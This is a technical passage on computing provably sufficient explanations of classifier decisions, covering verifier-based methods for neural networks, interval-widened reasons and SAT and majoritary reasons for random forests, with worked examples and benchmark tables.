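The guarantee is weaker because it does not cover inputs in which a free feature changes by more than ε. Two inputs that share a distance-restricted reason can therefore get different decisions if they are far apart on the other features, which cannot happen with an ordinary sufficient reason.

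A distance-restricted reason also depends on ε, so it means little unless ε is stated. In the single-unit network, the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 has the ordinary reason x₁ = 1. If ε is below 0.5, x₁ stays above 0.5 and the class can't change, so the distance-restricted reason is the empty set. This means that the decision is stable near the instance, not that the network ignores its inputs. A set that is sufficient for one ε is also sufficient for any smaller ε, but it may then contain more features than necessary.

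For images, ε is often very small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, a white pixel can darken only to 0.95. In the network that Shi and colleagues compiled, three white pixels guaranteed that an image would be classified as a 0, even if the rest of the image looked nothing like a 0. A distance-restricted reason can't reveal a weakness of this kind, because it covers only images that look almost the same as the original.

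### From general solvers to verifiers

The restriction made it possible to use neural-network verifiers, programs built to prove that no small change to an input can alter a network's decision. The deletion procedure has to check the same thing at each step, with some features held fixed.

*VeriX* (2022) took this approach with the verifier Marabou. It explained networks trained on MNIST, the traffic signs of the GTSRB dataset, and TaxiNet, a set of runway images. Each question had a limit of 300 seconds. For most traffic signs, the reasons consisted of pixels inside the sign, such as the arrow for "keep right" or the number 50 on a speed limit. For signs with irregular dark shapes, such as "road work", the reasons included the white background.

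Verifiers can save time by calculating bounds instead of exact outputs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, illustrate this with a network that has three inputs, three hidden units and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), the scores are 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2. To check whether the second and third inputs are sufficient, we keep them at 1 and let the first vary from 0 to 1. One hidden unit computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its output lies between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the network gives bounds of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so class 2 always scores higher and the two inputs are sufficient.

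If the ranges overlap, the set may still be sufficient, because the bounds allow combinations of values that can't occur together. The verifier can then choose a ReLU and consider two cases, one where its total is negative and one where it isn't. The bounds are tighter in each case, and the verifier keeps dividing the cases that are still undecided. De Palma and colleagues describe this method, called branch and bound, as the basis of the leading verifiers. Those verifiers also search directly for counterexamples by repeatedly adjusting the input in whichever direction brings it closer to a different class.

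The number of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers usually have a time limit. If the verifier doesn't finish in time, the procedure keeps the feature fixed. The resulting reason is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

### Making each question easier

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by merging hidden units that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs ranges that always contain the original network's scores, so any set of input features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

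In a simplified version of their example, merging all three hidden units widens the score ranges to 12–28 for class 1 and 31–59 for class 2. These still don't overlap, so the second and third inputs are sufficient together. Fixing only the third input gives ranges of 4–28 and 17–59, which overlap and so don't show whether that input is sufficient. The method then separates one of the units from the other two, which shrinks the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55 and proves that the third input is sufficient by itself.

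When a check on the smaller network fails, the verifier returns a possible counterexample, and the method runs it through the original network. If the original also changes its decision, the feature is necessary and stays fixed. Otherwise, the counterexample is only a result of the merging, so the method separates some of the merged units and repeats the check. Given enough time, it finds the same reason as the ordinary procedure.

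Bassan and colleagues found that this cut the average time by 41% on MNIST, by 36% on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes) and by 56% on GTSRB. With a time limit, it also gave shorter reasons, because it freed more pixels before time ran out:

| Dataset | Time limit (seconds) | Pixels fixed, ordinary procedure | Pixels fixed, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 408.7 | 204.4 |
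| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB | 10,000 | 502.4 | 230.6 |

They also tested Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that look for sufficient sets by sampling inputs, without proving that the sets are sufficient. At most 25% of the sets these methods returned were sufficient within the chosen distance, and on CIFAR-10 it was 3% for Anchors and 0% for SIS. Anchors took about a second per image, while the proofs took from two minutes on MNIST to almost three hours on GTSRB. Both sampling methods aim for sets that are nearly sufficient, and they may still find those, but they don't guarantee that a set is sufficient.

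De Palma and colleagues' program, FaVeX, saves time by reusing work from earlier questions, since each question differs from the previous one by only a feature or so. It starts from the cases into which the verifier divided the previous question, instead of dividing everything again. When it looks for a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the decision last time and varies only the newly freed feature. This second shortcut produced most of the gain on small networks.

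### Asking fewer questions

*VeriX* tests every pixel separately. Its successor, VeriX+, presented in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tries to free many pixels at once. If the verifier proves that a whole group can vary together, the program frees the group with a single query. If not, the program divides the group in half and tests each half. With the same order of pixels, this gives the same reason as testing them one by one.

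Dividing groups helps most when long runs of pixels can be freed. FaVeX begins this way but switches to single pixels the first time it reaches a pixel that it can't free, because further long runs are then unlikely. De Palma and colleagues compared the three strategies with the same verifier on 100 images per dataset:

| Network | Images | ε | Average reason (pixels) | One by one (seconds) | Halving groups (seconds) | FaVeX (seconds) |
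|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| 20 ReLUs | GTSRB | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| 100 ReLUs | MNIST | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| 100 ReLUs | GTSRB | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| 100 ReLUs | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

Features that can each be freed on their own can't always be freed together. In the function "x₁ or x₂", if both inputs are 1, we can free either one but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this with bounds that add up the effects of all the freed features. For each rival class, the verifier calculates a margin by which the predicted class is ahead, and the most that each feature could reduce that margin. If the summed reductions for a group of features stay within the margin for every rival, the whole group can be freed without further checks.

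In an example from the FAME paper's appendix, the margins over two rival classes are 10 and 20. Freeing feature A would reduce them by 2 and 8, feature B by 7 and 4, and feature C by 3 and 3. Finding the largest group of features that can be freed together is a knapsack problem, which is hard when there are several rivals, so FAME uses a simple rule. It calculates the largest share of any margin that each feature would use up, and first frees the feature for which this share is smallest. This is C, at 30%. Next is A, at 40%, which brings the total reductions to 5 and 11. Freeing B as well would bring the first total to 12, more than the margin of 10, so B stays fixed.

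A network's output isn't a sum of separate effects, so the costs are overestimates and FAME may fix more features than necessary. After freeing a group, it therefore recalculates the costs for a smaller region, in which only a limited number of the remaining features can change. VeriX+ can then remove any features that are still unnecessary. The table gives averages from the paper's tests, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB.

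| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

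FAME can give a shorter reason than VeriX+ even before the final step, because VeriX+ looks for a minimal reason rather than the shortest one. Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME's reasons are consistently shorter, but they were longer on the fully connected GTSRB network. The gain in speed is clearer, since FAME on its own was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks.

### Networks that add up separate effects

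In one kind of network, the effects really are separate. A neural additive model has a small network for each feature and adds their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, the decision is yes if the sum is at least zero. Naive Bayes has the same form, so the shortcut described earlier also works here. Fixing the features with the largest possible losses first gives a smallest reason. Finding one is infeasible for most other networks.

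Because the exact worst value of each small network is unknown, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use a verifier in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* to find a range that contains each loss. They narrow the ranges until none overlap, which lets them rank the features. To find how many of the top-ranked features are needed, the method first tests the top half or so, then more or fewer depending on the result. With 30 features, about five checks of the full model are enough.

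They compared this with the deletion procedure, using an order based on how sensitive the model is to each feature:

| Dataset | Smallest reason | Time (seconds) | Reason from deletion | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 36 | 16.27 | 637 |
| CREDIT | 3.76 | 133 | 3.82 | 408 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 318 | 9.45 | 250 |

The new method took longer on FICO HELOC, a credit-risk dataset, but found much shorter reasons. The verifier was also essential. When the researchers replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the resulting reasons on CREDIT and 25% of those on FICO HELOC were sufficient. The drawback is that an additive model can't represent interactions between features, such as an income that matters only when debts are high.

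### Widening values into ranges

A reason such as "height = 180 cm and age = 56" covers very few people, even if the decision would be the same at 179 cm. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) starts with an ordinary sufficient reason and widens each value into a range that still guarantees the decision.

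An earlier method widened the ranges in small steps and checked each step with a solver. This is slow, but larger steps can overshoot and leave the range too narrow. Rocha Filho and colleagues instead use a MILP solver to find the nearest value above the original at which the decision can change. They set the upper limit just below that value and find the lower limit in the same way with a second solver call. In the single-unit network, this widens the reason x₁ = 1 to "x₁ is above 0.5".

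This method, called Onestep, can leave little or no room to widen later features. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and both are 0.8 in the instance. If we widen x₁ first, it can fall almost to 0.2. Then x₂ can't fall at all, and the reason covers about 16% of all possible inputs. A second method, Twostep, first widens each feature part of the way, then widens them again as far as possible. If the first step widens each feature halfway to its limit, x₁ can eventually fall to about 0.35 and x₂ to about 0.65, and the reason covers about 23% of inputs.

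The researchers tested both methods on 12 datasets with neural networks and support vector machines, another type of classifier. Twostep's reasons covered up to 72.6% more instances than Onestep's but took 55.65% longer to compute.

### The largest networks so far

De Palma and colleagues explained the largest network in these experiments, a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. It had been trained to resist small changes in the input. With a limit of 60 seconds per question, the standard procedure took about four hours for each MNIST image and seven hours for each CIFAR-10 image. The MNIST reasons contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The procedure kept each of these pixels only because the verifier ran out of time without finding a counterexample.

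De Palma and colleagues therefore mark a pixel as unknown when the verifier runs out of time on it, but leave it free in later questions, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final reason consists of the unknown pixels and those for which the verifier found a counterexample. On MNIST, this took about 74 minutes per image and gave a reason of 457 pixels on average, 207 of them with a counterexample. On CIFAR-10, it took about 109 minutes and gave 733 pixels, 467 with a counterexample. These averages come from only three images per dataset.

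In this procedure, a counterexample shows only that the decision can change when the pixel varies together with the unknown pixels. The pixel might still be superfluous if the unknown ones were fixed. This happens in the paper's small example, where the standard procedure frees one of nine features that the new procedure keeps. The reasons are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are minimal.

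Boumazouza and colleagues applied FAME, with ε = 2/255, to a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The network had five convolutional and two linear layers and classified CIFAR-10 images. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. A single round of FAME freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes. The reported average for the complete method is lower, at 241 pixels. Its last stage can only free more pixels, so the two averages presumably come from different sets of images.

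None of the networks in these experiments is a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. De Palma and colleagues write that verifiers will have to improve before their approach can extend to other kinds of networks at scale. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to prove how a small part of a modified transformer closes quotation marks on 1,280 chosen prompts. The transformer is the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the researchers removed a standard component and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs. The proof explains a mechanism inside the model, but does not identify which words in a prompt are enough to guarantee the output.

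## What counts as a reason when features are not yes-or-no?

Any small change in a real-valued input can change a neural network's scores. But a decision tree only compares each feature with a few fixed thresholds, so it treats all values between two neighboring thresholds the same. A continuous feature can therefore be replaced by one with finitely many values, and the logical methods for yes-or-no features nearly apply. But a feature with three or more values allows kinds of reasons that a yes-or-no feature does not.

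### From thresholds to intervals

Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, give an example of a tree with two continuous features, X and Y. The tree compares X with 2 and 6, and Y with −7. These thresholds cut X into three intervals and Y into two, so the infinitely many possible inputs fall into six groups:

| | Y below −7 | Y at least −7 |
|---|---|---|
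| X below 2 | no | yes |
| X from 2 to below 6 | yes | yes |
| X at least 6 | no | no |

For a random forest, we pool the thresholds of all the trees. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) describes a forest of three trees that classifies iris flowers. One tree compares the petal width with 1.55, another with 0.75, and the third with 0.75 and 1.65. These three distinct thresholds divide petal width into four intervals. The other three features have one threshold each, so the forest can distinguish at most 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 groups of flowers.

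### Widening a value instead of dropping it

With yes-or-no features, the only way to make a reason less demanding is to drop a feature from it. If a feature has three or more values, we can also keep the feature and allow a set of values instead of one. Dropping the feature is the same as allowing every value.

The tree gives a yes to the input X = 3, Y = 12. If a reason may use only the input's own intervals, the only sufficient reason is "X is between 2 and 6", which guarantees a yes whatever Y is. But the tree also gives a yes to every input with X below 6 and Y at least −7. This condition allows more values of X but restricts Y. Neither condition includes the other, since only the first covers X = 3, Y = −20 and only the second covers X = 0, Y = 12. Choi and colleagues count both as reasons.

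The definition of a prime implicant can be extended to features that are not yes-or-no by letting a literal be any set of one feature's values, except the empty set and the full set. An implicant is prime if it would no longer guarantee the decision after any of its literals was dropped or widened. As before, the reasons for a decision are the prime implicants that are true of the instance.

A widened set can have a gap. For example, the decision for the input X = 10, Y = −20 is no, and there are two reasons for it. The first is that X is at least 6. The second is that Y is below −7 and X is either below 2 or at least 6, which leaves a gap in X from 2 up to 6.

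### Three ways to encode the intervals

Most software for finding prime implicants accepts only yes-or-no variables, so a program has to represent each interval of X by several bits. Choi and colleagues compare three encodings:

| | Prefix | Highest-bit | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| X below 2 | 00 | 00 | 100 |
| X from 2 to below 6 | 10 | 10 | 010 |
| X at least 6 | 11 | 01 or 11 | 001 |

A Boolean term fixes some bits and leaves the others open. In the prefix encoding, "X is below 6" corresponds to the term "the second bit is off". But the codes for "below 2 or at least 6" are 00 and 11, which differ in both bits, so any term that covers both also covers 10. The encoding therefore cannot express any reason that contains a set with a gap.

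In the highest-bit encoding, the last bit that is on determines the interval. The same set has the codes 00, 01 and 11, and the software finds two prime implicants for them. One is "the second bit is on", which means that X is at least 6 and is therefore narrower than the reason we want. The other is "the first bit is off", which doesn't correspond to any set of intervals because it covers only one of the two codes for "at least 6".

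The one-hot encoding has one bit for each interval, and exactly one bit is on. It keeps all the reasons only if we describe sets by the bits that are off. Choi and colleagues therefore write "X is between 2 and 6" as "the first and third bits are off", rather than the more obvious "the second bit is on". To widen this to "X is below 6", we drop the condition on the first bit. Widening a set always means dropping a condition, and algorithms for Boolean prime implicants work by testing which conditions can be dropped. The set with a gap is "the second bit is off".

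The rule that exactly one bit is on also needs care. If the first and third bits are off, the code can be 010 or 000, and 000 doesn't stand for any interval. Programs usually add the rule to the formula, but then 000 makes the formula false, so "X is between 2 and 6" is no longer an implicant. Choi and colleagues therefore compute the prime implicants of "if the code is valid, the decision is yes", which 000 can't make false. They keep the terms that only switch bits off and that allow at least one valid code, and prove that these correspond exactly to the prime implicants of the original function. Programs that find reasons by using a solver to check whether the decision can change don't need these precautions.

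### General sufficient reasons

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use the example of a patient called Susan, who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A classifier judges her susceptible to a disease. For patients aged 55 or over, it makes these decisions:

| Blood type | Underweight | Normal weight | Overweight |
|---|---|---|---|
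| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| AB | yes | no | yes |
| O | no | no | yes |

Susan's ordinary sufficient reasons are her age and blood type together, and her age and weight together. Ji and Darwiche's general sufficient reasons are "55 or over, with blood type A or B" and "55 or over and overweight". The first shows that the decision would have been the same if her blood type were B instead of A.

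A general sufficient reason must be a prime implicant, in the extended sense, that is true of the instance, and no other such prime implicant may use only some of its features. The second condition excludes some reasons that Choi and colleagues accept. For X = 3, Y = 12, it excludes "X is below 6 and Y is at least −7", because "X is between 2 and 6" uses only X. For Susan, it excludes "55 or over, not type O and not of normal weight".

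Ji and Darwiche argue that without this condition, a reason can include features that weren't needed. The excluded reason for X = 3, Y = 12 suggests that Y mattered, although X = 3 was enough by itself. With the condition, replacing each set in a general sufficient reason with the instance's own value always gives an ordinary sufficient reason, and every ordinary one arises this way. But the condition also loses some information, since neither of Susan's general sufficient reasons covers an underweight patient of 60 with type AB, whom the classifier also judges susceptible.

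The general reason for a decision does cover such patients. It is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and that consists of statements about single features, each true of the instance, joined by "and" and "or". Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, give Susan's as the conjunction of three conditions:

- she is 55 or over;
- her blood type is A, B or AB, or her weight is normal or over;
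- her blood type is A or B, or she is underweight or overweight.

Another patient satisfies the general reason if the classifier judges them susceptible and would still do so after we changed any of their features to match Susan's. The underweight patient with type AB satisfies it. The complete reason, which combines the ordinary sufficient reasons, is stricter and covers only patients who share enough features with Susan to guarantee the decision. It excludes this patient, who shares only her age group.

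Darwiche considers the extra information particularly important for numeric features, because a complete reason can include only the interval that contains the instance's value. But a general reason can be so weak that it is no longer specific to the instance. For X = 3, Y = 12, the general reason covers every input that the tree classifies as yes.

### General necessary reasons

Susan's ordinary necessary reasons are "55 or over" and "type A or overweight". To violate the second, we must change her blood type to B, AB or O and her weight to underweight or normal, which gives six combinations. The decision changes only for type O with either weight and for type AB with normal weight. With the other three combinations, she still gets a yes. An ordinary necessary reason guarantees only that at least one way of violating it changes the decision.

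A general necessary reason is a disjunction of statements about different features, each true of the instance, such that every way of violating it changes the decision if the other features stay the same. It must also be as strong as possible and may not use more features than necessary. Besides her age, Susan has two:

- "type A, B or AB, or overweight", which we can violate only with type O and a weight that is under or normal;
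- "type A or B, or underweight or overweight", which we can violate only with a normal weight and type AB or O.

All these changes lead to a no. Together, the two reasons also include all three combinations that work, so a person can now use them to find out what would change the decision.

Ji and Darwiche also describe a second classifier that makes the same decision about Susan, with the same ordinary sufficient reasons and the same ordinary necessary reasons. Its general sufficient reasons are different: "55 or over, with type A or O" and "55 or over, with a weight that is normal or over". If Susan had type O and a normal weight, the first classifier would change its decision and the second would not. The ordinary reasons don't show this difference, which is a strong argument for using the general ones whenever features have more than two values.

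### Inflated explanations

Computing the general reason requires a suitable diagram or circuit of the whole classifier. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues avoid this in *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023). They start from a single ordinary sufficient reason and widen the set of values allowed for each feature, one feature at a time. The result is an inflated explanation, in which no feature's set can grow further without breaking the guarantee that the decision stays the same.

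In one example, a classifier predicts whether a driver is an accident risk. It classifies adults as safe, and young adults and seniors as a risk if their car is red, blue, green or black. For a young adult with a red car, the ordinary reason includes both features. The algorithm first tests other ages. It adds "senior", which leaves the decision unchanged, but not "adult", which would change it. It then tests the other colours, adding blue, green and black and rejecting silver and white. The explanation becomes "a young adult or senior with a red, blue, green or black car".

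For numeric features, this is the small-step method that Rocha Filho and colleagues later replaced with Onestep. With trees, the algorithm can add whole intervals, so it doesn't need a step size.

As with Onestep, widening one feature can leave less room to widen the next, so an inflated explanation is maximal (no feature can be widened further) but may not be the largest one.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on random forests of 100 trees for 38 datasets. Computing an inflated explanation took 7.11 seconds on average, and the averages for single datasets ranged from 0.02 to 144.48 seconds. The slowest dataset had 33 features, and computing an ordinary reason for it took only 0.80 seconds. The algorithm widened at least some values on all but three datasets. On a dataset of real and forged banknotes, it added about 157 intervals on average. Such counts show that the exact value rarely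 mattered, but they don't measure how many more inputs the explanation covers, because a forest can cut a small range into hundreds of intervals.

### The most general explanation

Izza and colleagues (2025) look for the explanation that covers the largest share of all possible inputs. They calculate this share by taking the fraction of each feature's range that the explanation allows and multiplying these fractions together. The fraction for a free feature is 1.

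For example, suppose ages run from 20 to 80 and weights from 50 to 150 kilograms, and a classifier predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged 60 or over who weighs at least 80 kilograms. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kilograms, the most general explanation is "60 or over and at least 80 kilograms". It covers a third of the age range and 70% of the weight range, or about 23% of all inputs.

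Like the search for a smallest reason, the algorithm tests one candidate after another and uses each counterexample to narrow the choice. Each candidate is now the largest region around the instance that earlier counterexamples don't rule out. To find it, a solver maximises the logarithm of the coverage, which turns the product into a sum. For X = 3, Y = 12 in Choi and colleagues' tree, suppose that X runs from 0 to 10 and Y from −20 to 45. The search might then go like this:

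| Proposed region | Coverage | Counterexample | What the next region must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all inputs | 100% | X = 8, Y = 12 | X below 6 |
| X below 6 | 60% | X = 1, Y = −10 | also X at least 2, or Y at least −7 |
| X below 6, Y at least −7 | 48% | none | |

The alternative in the last step, "X is between 2 and 6", covers only 40%. So the algorithm returns the reason that Ji and Darwiche exclude because it uses more features than necessary. The paper's definition would exclude it too, since the features must form an ordinary sufficient reason, but the algorithm doesn't enforce this. The two goals conflict here because the explanation with the fewest features isn't the one that covers the most inputs. The algorithm also considers only unbroken ranges, so it never returns a set of values with a gap.

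Izza and colleagues compared inflated and most general explanations for random forests on 12 numeric datasets, using 25 instances from each. The table gives average coverage and time for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Coverage, inflated | Time (seconds) | Coverage, most general | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bupa | 0.39% | 0.15 | 4.20% | 13.02 |
| wine-recog | 1.51% | 0.27 | 3.49% | 196.06 |
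| appendicitis | 5.30% | 0.16 | 18.44% | 97.23 |
| iris | 9.65% | 0.20 | 9.85% | 0.63 |
| banknote | 11.84% | 0.12 | 24.11% | 20.98 |
| car | 52.42% | 0.21 | 53.61% | 0.14 |

On half of the datasets, coverage at least doubled on average, and for some instances it grew several thousandfold. On others, such as iris and car, the inflated explanation was already almost as general. Gurobi, a solver for mixed-integer programs, finished every test within the 15-minute limit. A MaxSAT solver, which looks for an assignment that satisfies as many weighted conditions as possible, ran out of time on some instances from four datasets, including 20 of the 25 from wine-recog.

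Coverage of this kind treats all combinations of values as equally likely, although most may never occur. Izza and colleagues suggest weighting each interval by the share of the training data it contains, but this still ignores how the features depend on one another. Rocha Filho and colleagues instead counted the real instances covered by the ranges they computed with Onestep and Twostep. On the five datasets with 13 or more features, the widened reasons for neural networks covered between 1.00 and 1.07 instances on average, hardly any besides the one they explained. Twostep's largest average gain over Onestep, 72.6%, was an increase from 1.46 to 2.52 instances. On a blood donor dataset with only four features, both methods' reasons covered about 150 instances or more.

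## How are reasons computed for the vote of a random forest?

A single decision tree is easy to explain. To check whether some of an instance's values guarantee the tree's decision, we look at every leaf with a different class. If every path to such a leaf contradicts at least one of those values, the decision can't change. This check takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

A random forest decides by a vote of its trees, so no single path leads to its decision. The decision changes only when a single input changes the votes of enough trees, and an input that changes one tree's vote may not change the others. With 100 trees of 20 leaves each, there are 20¹⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf per tree, although most are impossible because the paths contradict one another. To compute a reason, one can search these combinations with a SAT solver, use a stricter condition that is easy to check tree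 by tree, or compile the whole forest into a circuit.

### A forest as a SAT problem

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, illustrate their method with a forest that predicts whether a patient has heart disease. It has three trees:

- Tree 1 votes yes if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes yes if the patient has poor circulation and weighs more than 75.
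- Tree 3 votes yes if the patient has good circulation and blocked arteries, or poor circulation and chest pain.

One patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation and chest pain, and weighs 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote yes and tree 2 votes no, so the forest predicts heart disease.

To explain this decision, the method uses three groups of constraints. The first describes the trees, with one rule for each path, such as "if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain, tree 1 votes yes". The second requires the opposite result, with at least two trees voting no. The third consists of the patient's four values.

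These constraints contradict one another, because the forest votes yes for this patient. As before, a minimal group of the patient's values that is enough to cause the contradiction is a sufficient reason. Logicians call such a group a minimal unsatisfiable subset, and the simplest way to find one is the deletion procedure used for neural networks:

| Value to free | Can the forest now vote no? | Result |
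|---|---|---|
| weight | No, trees 1 and 3 still vote yes | stays free |
| circulation | No, tree 3 votes yes because of the arteries if circulation is good, and because of the chest pain if it is poor | stays free |
| chest pain | Yes, if circulation is poor and there is no chest pain | fixed again |
| blocked arteries | Yes, if circulation is good and the arteries are clear | fixed again |

The reason is therefore "blocked arteries and chest pain". It is the only one for this patient, because the forest would vote no if either were missing and the other values stayed the same.

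Each interval between a feature's thresholds gets its own yes-or-no variable, so the constraints contain no numbers. Weight needs only two variables, "above 75" and "75 or below". For features with more intervals, conditions that cover several intervals are defined using conditions that cover fewer. For example, "below the third threshold" becomes "below the second threshold, or between the second and the third".

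Izza and Marques-Silva first tried an SMT encoding in which the solver adds up the votes as numbers. They then replaced the sum with purely logical constraints, which use extra variables to count the trees that vote for a class. This made the method much faster.

If there are more than two classes, the second group requires some rival class to beat the predicted one. Two comparisons are enough for any number of rivals, because the solver can choose which rival to test. One comparison is for rivals that would win a tie with the predicted class, and the other is for rivals that would lose it.

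### How fast the SAT method is

Izza and Marques-Silva tested the method on 32 datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 26 classes. Each forest had 100 trees of depth 3 to 8. They trained the forests with scikit-learn but had the trees decide by majority vote instead of averaging their probabilities, so the guarantees don't automatically hold for a standard scikit-learn forest.

They compared the running times with those of Anchor, the sampling method that rarely returned sufficient sets in the experiments on neural networks. The table covers seven of the datasets.

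| Dataset | Features | Classes | SAT method, average (seconds) | SAT method, slowest (seconds) | Anchor, average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 12.43 |
| spambase | 57 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 6.18 |
| sonar | 60 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 23.02 |
| vowel | 13 | 11 | 1.15 | 4.52 | 1.67 |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 1.61 | 6.91 | 2.48 |
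| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 2.78 | 14.64 | 28.15 |

The average time was below one second on all datasets except the last three in the table. The SAT method was faster than Anchor on 8,438 of 8,746 instances, and Anchor took 14.22 times as long on average. Anchor slows down when there are many features, and the SAT method slows down when there are many classes. On "vowel" and "letter", Anchor was faster for about a third of the instances.

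This is a strong result for an exact method, since checking a reason for a forest is hard in the worst case. For neural networks, finding the proofs took much longer than running Anchor. Anchor also still has the advantage that it only needs to run the classifier, while the SAT method needs access to the trees.

Some of the reasons were long. The deletion procedure finds one counterexample for each feature that stays fixed, so the number of counterexamples gives the length of the reason. There were about 2 counterexamples per instance on ann-thyroid (21 features), 22 on ionosphere (34 features) and 36 on sonar (60 features).

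It is also unclear how well the method scales to larger forests. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that SAT-based methods often fail to scale as the trees become deeper and more numerous. They turn instead to rule ensembles, which are structurally simpler than tree ensembles.

### Guaranteeing a majority tree by tree

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proposes majoritary reasons, which can be computed without a solver. A majoritary reason is a minimal set of the instance's values that guarantees the votes of more than half of the trees, each considered separately. In the heart-disease forest, blocked arteries and chest pain guarantee that trees 1 and 3 both vote yes, so they are a majoritary reason as well as a sufficient one.

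To find a majoritary reason, a program starts with the whole instance and tries to drop each value in turn. It checks each tree on its own, as described at the start of this section, and drops the value if more than half of the trees are still certain to vote for the decision. The running time is at most proportional to the number of features times the total number of nodes in the forest.

A majoritary reason always guarantees the forest's decision, because the same majority of trees votes for that decision whatever values the other features take. But a set of feature values can also guarantee the decision when different trees make up the majority for different inputs. Majoritary reasons don't cover these cases, so they can contain superfluous values.

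Audemard and colleagues give an example with three trees that recognise Cattleya orchids. The features are whether a plant has fragrant flowers, has one or two leaves, has large flowers, and is sympodial, which means that each new shoot branches off from an older one. One plant has one or two leaves and none of the other features, and the forest decides that it is not a Cattleya. Not being sympodial is a sufficient reason on its own:

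- Tree 1 votes no for every plant that isn't sympodial.
- If such a plant does not have one or two leaves, tree 2 also votes no.
- If it does have one or two leaves, tree 3 also votes no.

There are always at least two votes against, but only tree 1's vote is certain in advance. A majoritary reason has to guarantee a second tree's vote too, which requires another value. The plant has three majoritary reasons:

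- it is not sympodial and has no fragrant flowers;
- it is not sympodial and has one or two leaves;
- it has one or two leaves, no fragrant flowers and no large flowers.

Each of these majoritary reasons contains a superfluous value. In the third, it is the number of leaves, because the absence of fragrant and large flowers is already sufficient. The example shows that a sufficient reason need not be majoritary, contrary to what Audemard and colleagues write in their introduction. They also prove that in a forest of three or more trees, every majoritary reason for a decision may contain arbitrarily many more features than any sufficient reason.

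### Majoritary reasons in practice

Audemard and colleagues compared majoritary reasons with sufficient reasons on 15 datasets with two classes. They explained 250 instances from each dataset, with a limit of 600 seconds per explanation. The majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter.

This is surprising, because removing the superfluous values from a majoritary reason gives a sufficient reason that is at least as short. The design of the experiment probably explains the result. For each majoritary reason, the researchers tried 50 random orders of the values and kept the shortest result, but they don't describe doing the same for sufficient reasons. The comparison therefore shows that majoritary reasons can be computed quickly enough to repeat the process many times, not that they are inherently shorter.

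The search for a smallest sufficient reason finished for only 10 instances, all from one dataset. A smallest majoritary reason is easier to find with a MaxSAT solver, which must keep enough values to guarantee the votes of more than half of the trees and drops as many of the others as it can.

Audemard and colleagues present two datasets in detail. The "placement" dataset describes 215 students by 13 features and records whether they got a job. Its forests have 25 trees, and the solver found a smallest majoritary reason for every instance within the 600-second limit, usually quickly. The "gisette" dataset consists of handwritten 4s and 9s described by 5,000 features. Its forests have 85 trees, and the solver never finished within the limit.

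But the solver can be useful even if it doesn't finish. It first looks for any set of values that guarantees a majority, then for sets that leave out more and more values. Each set it finds is sufficient for the forest's decision. On gisette, the sets it had found after 10 seconds were much shorter than the ordinary sufficient reasons, and they became only slightly shorter with more time. For large forests, stopping the solver early is a good way to get a short explanation that is still guaranteed to be sufficient.

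### Answer set programming

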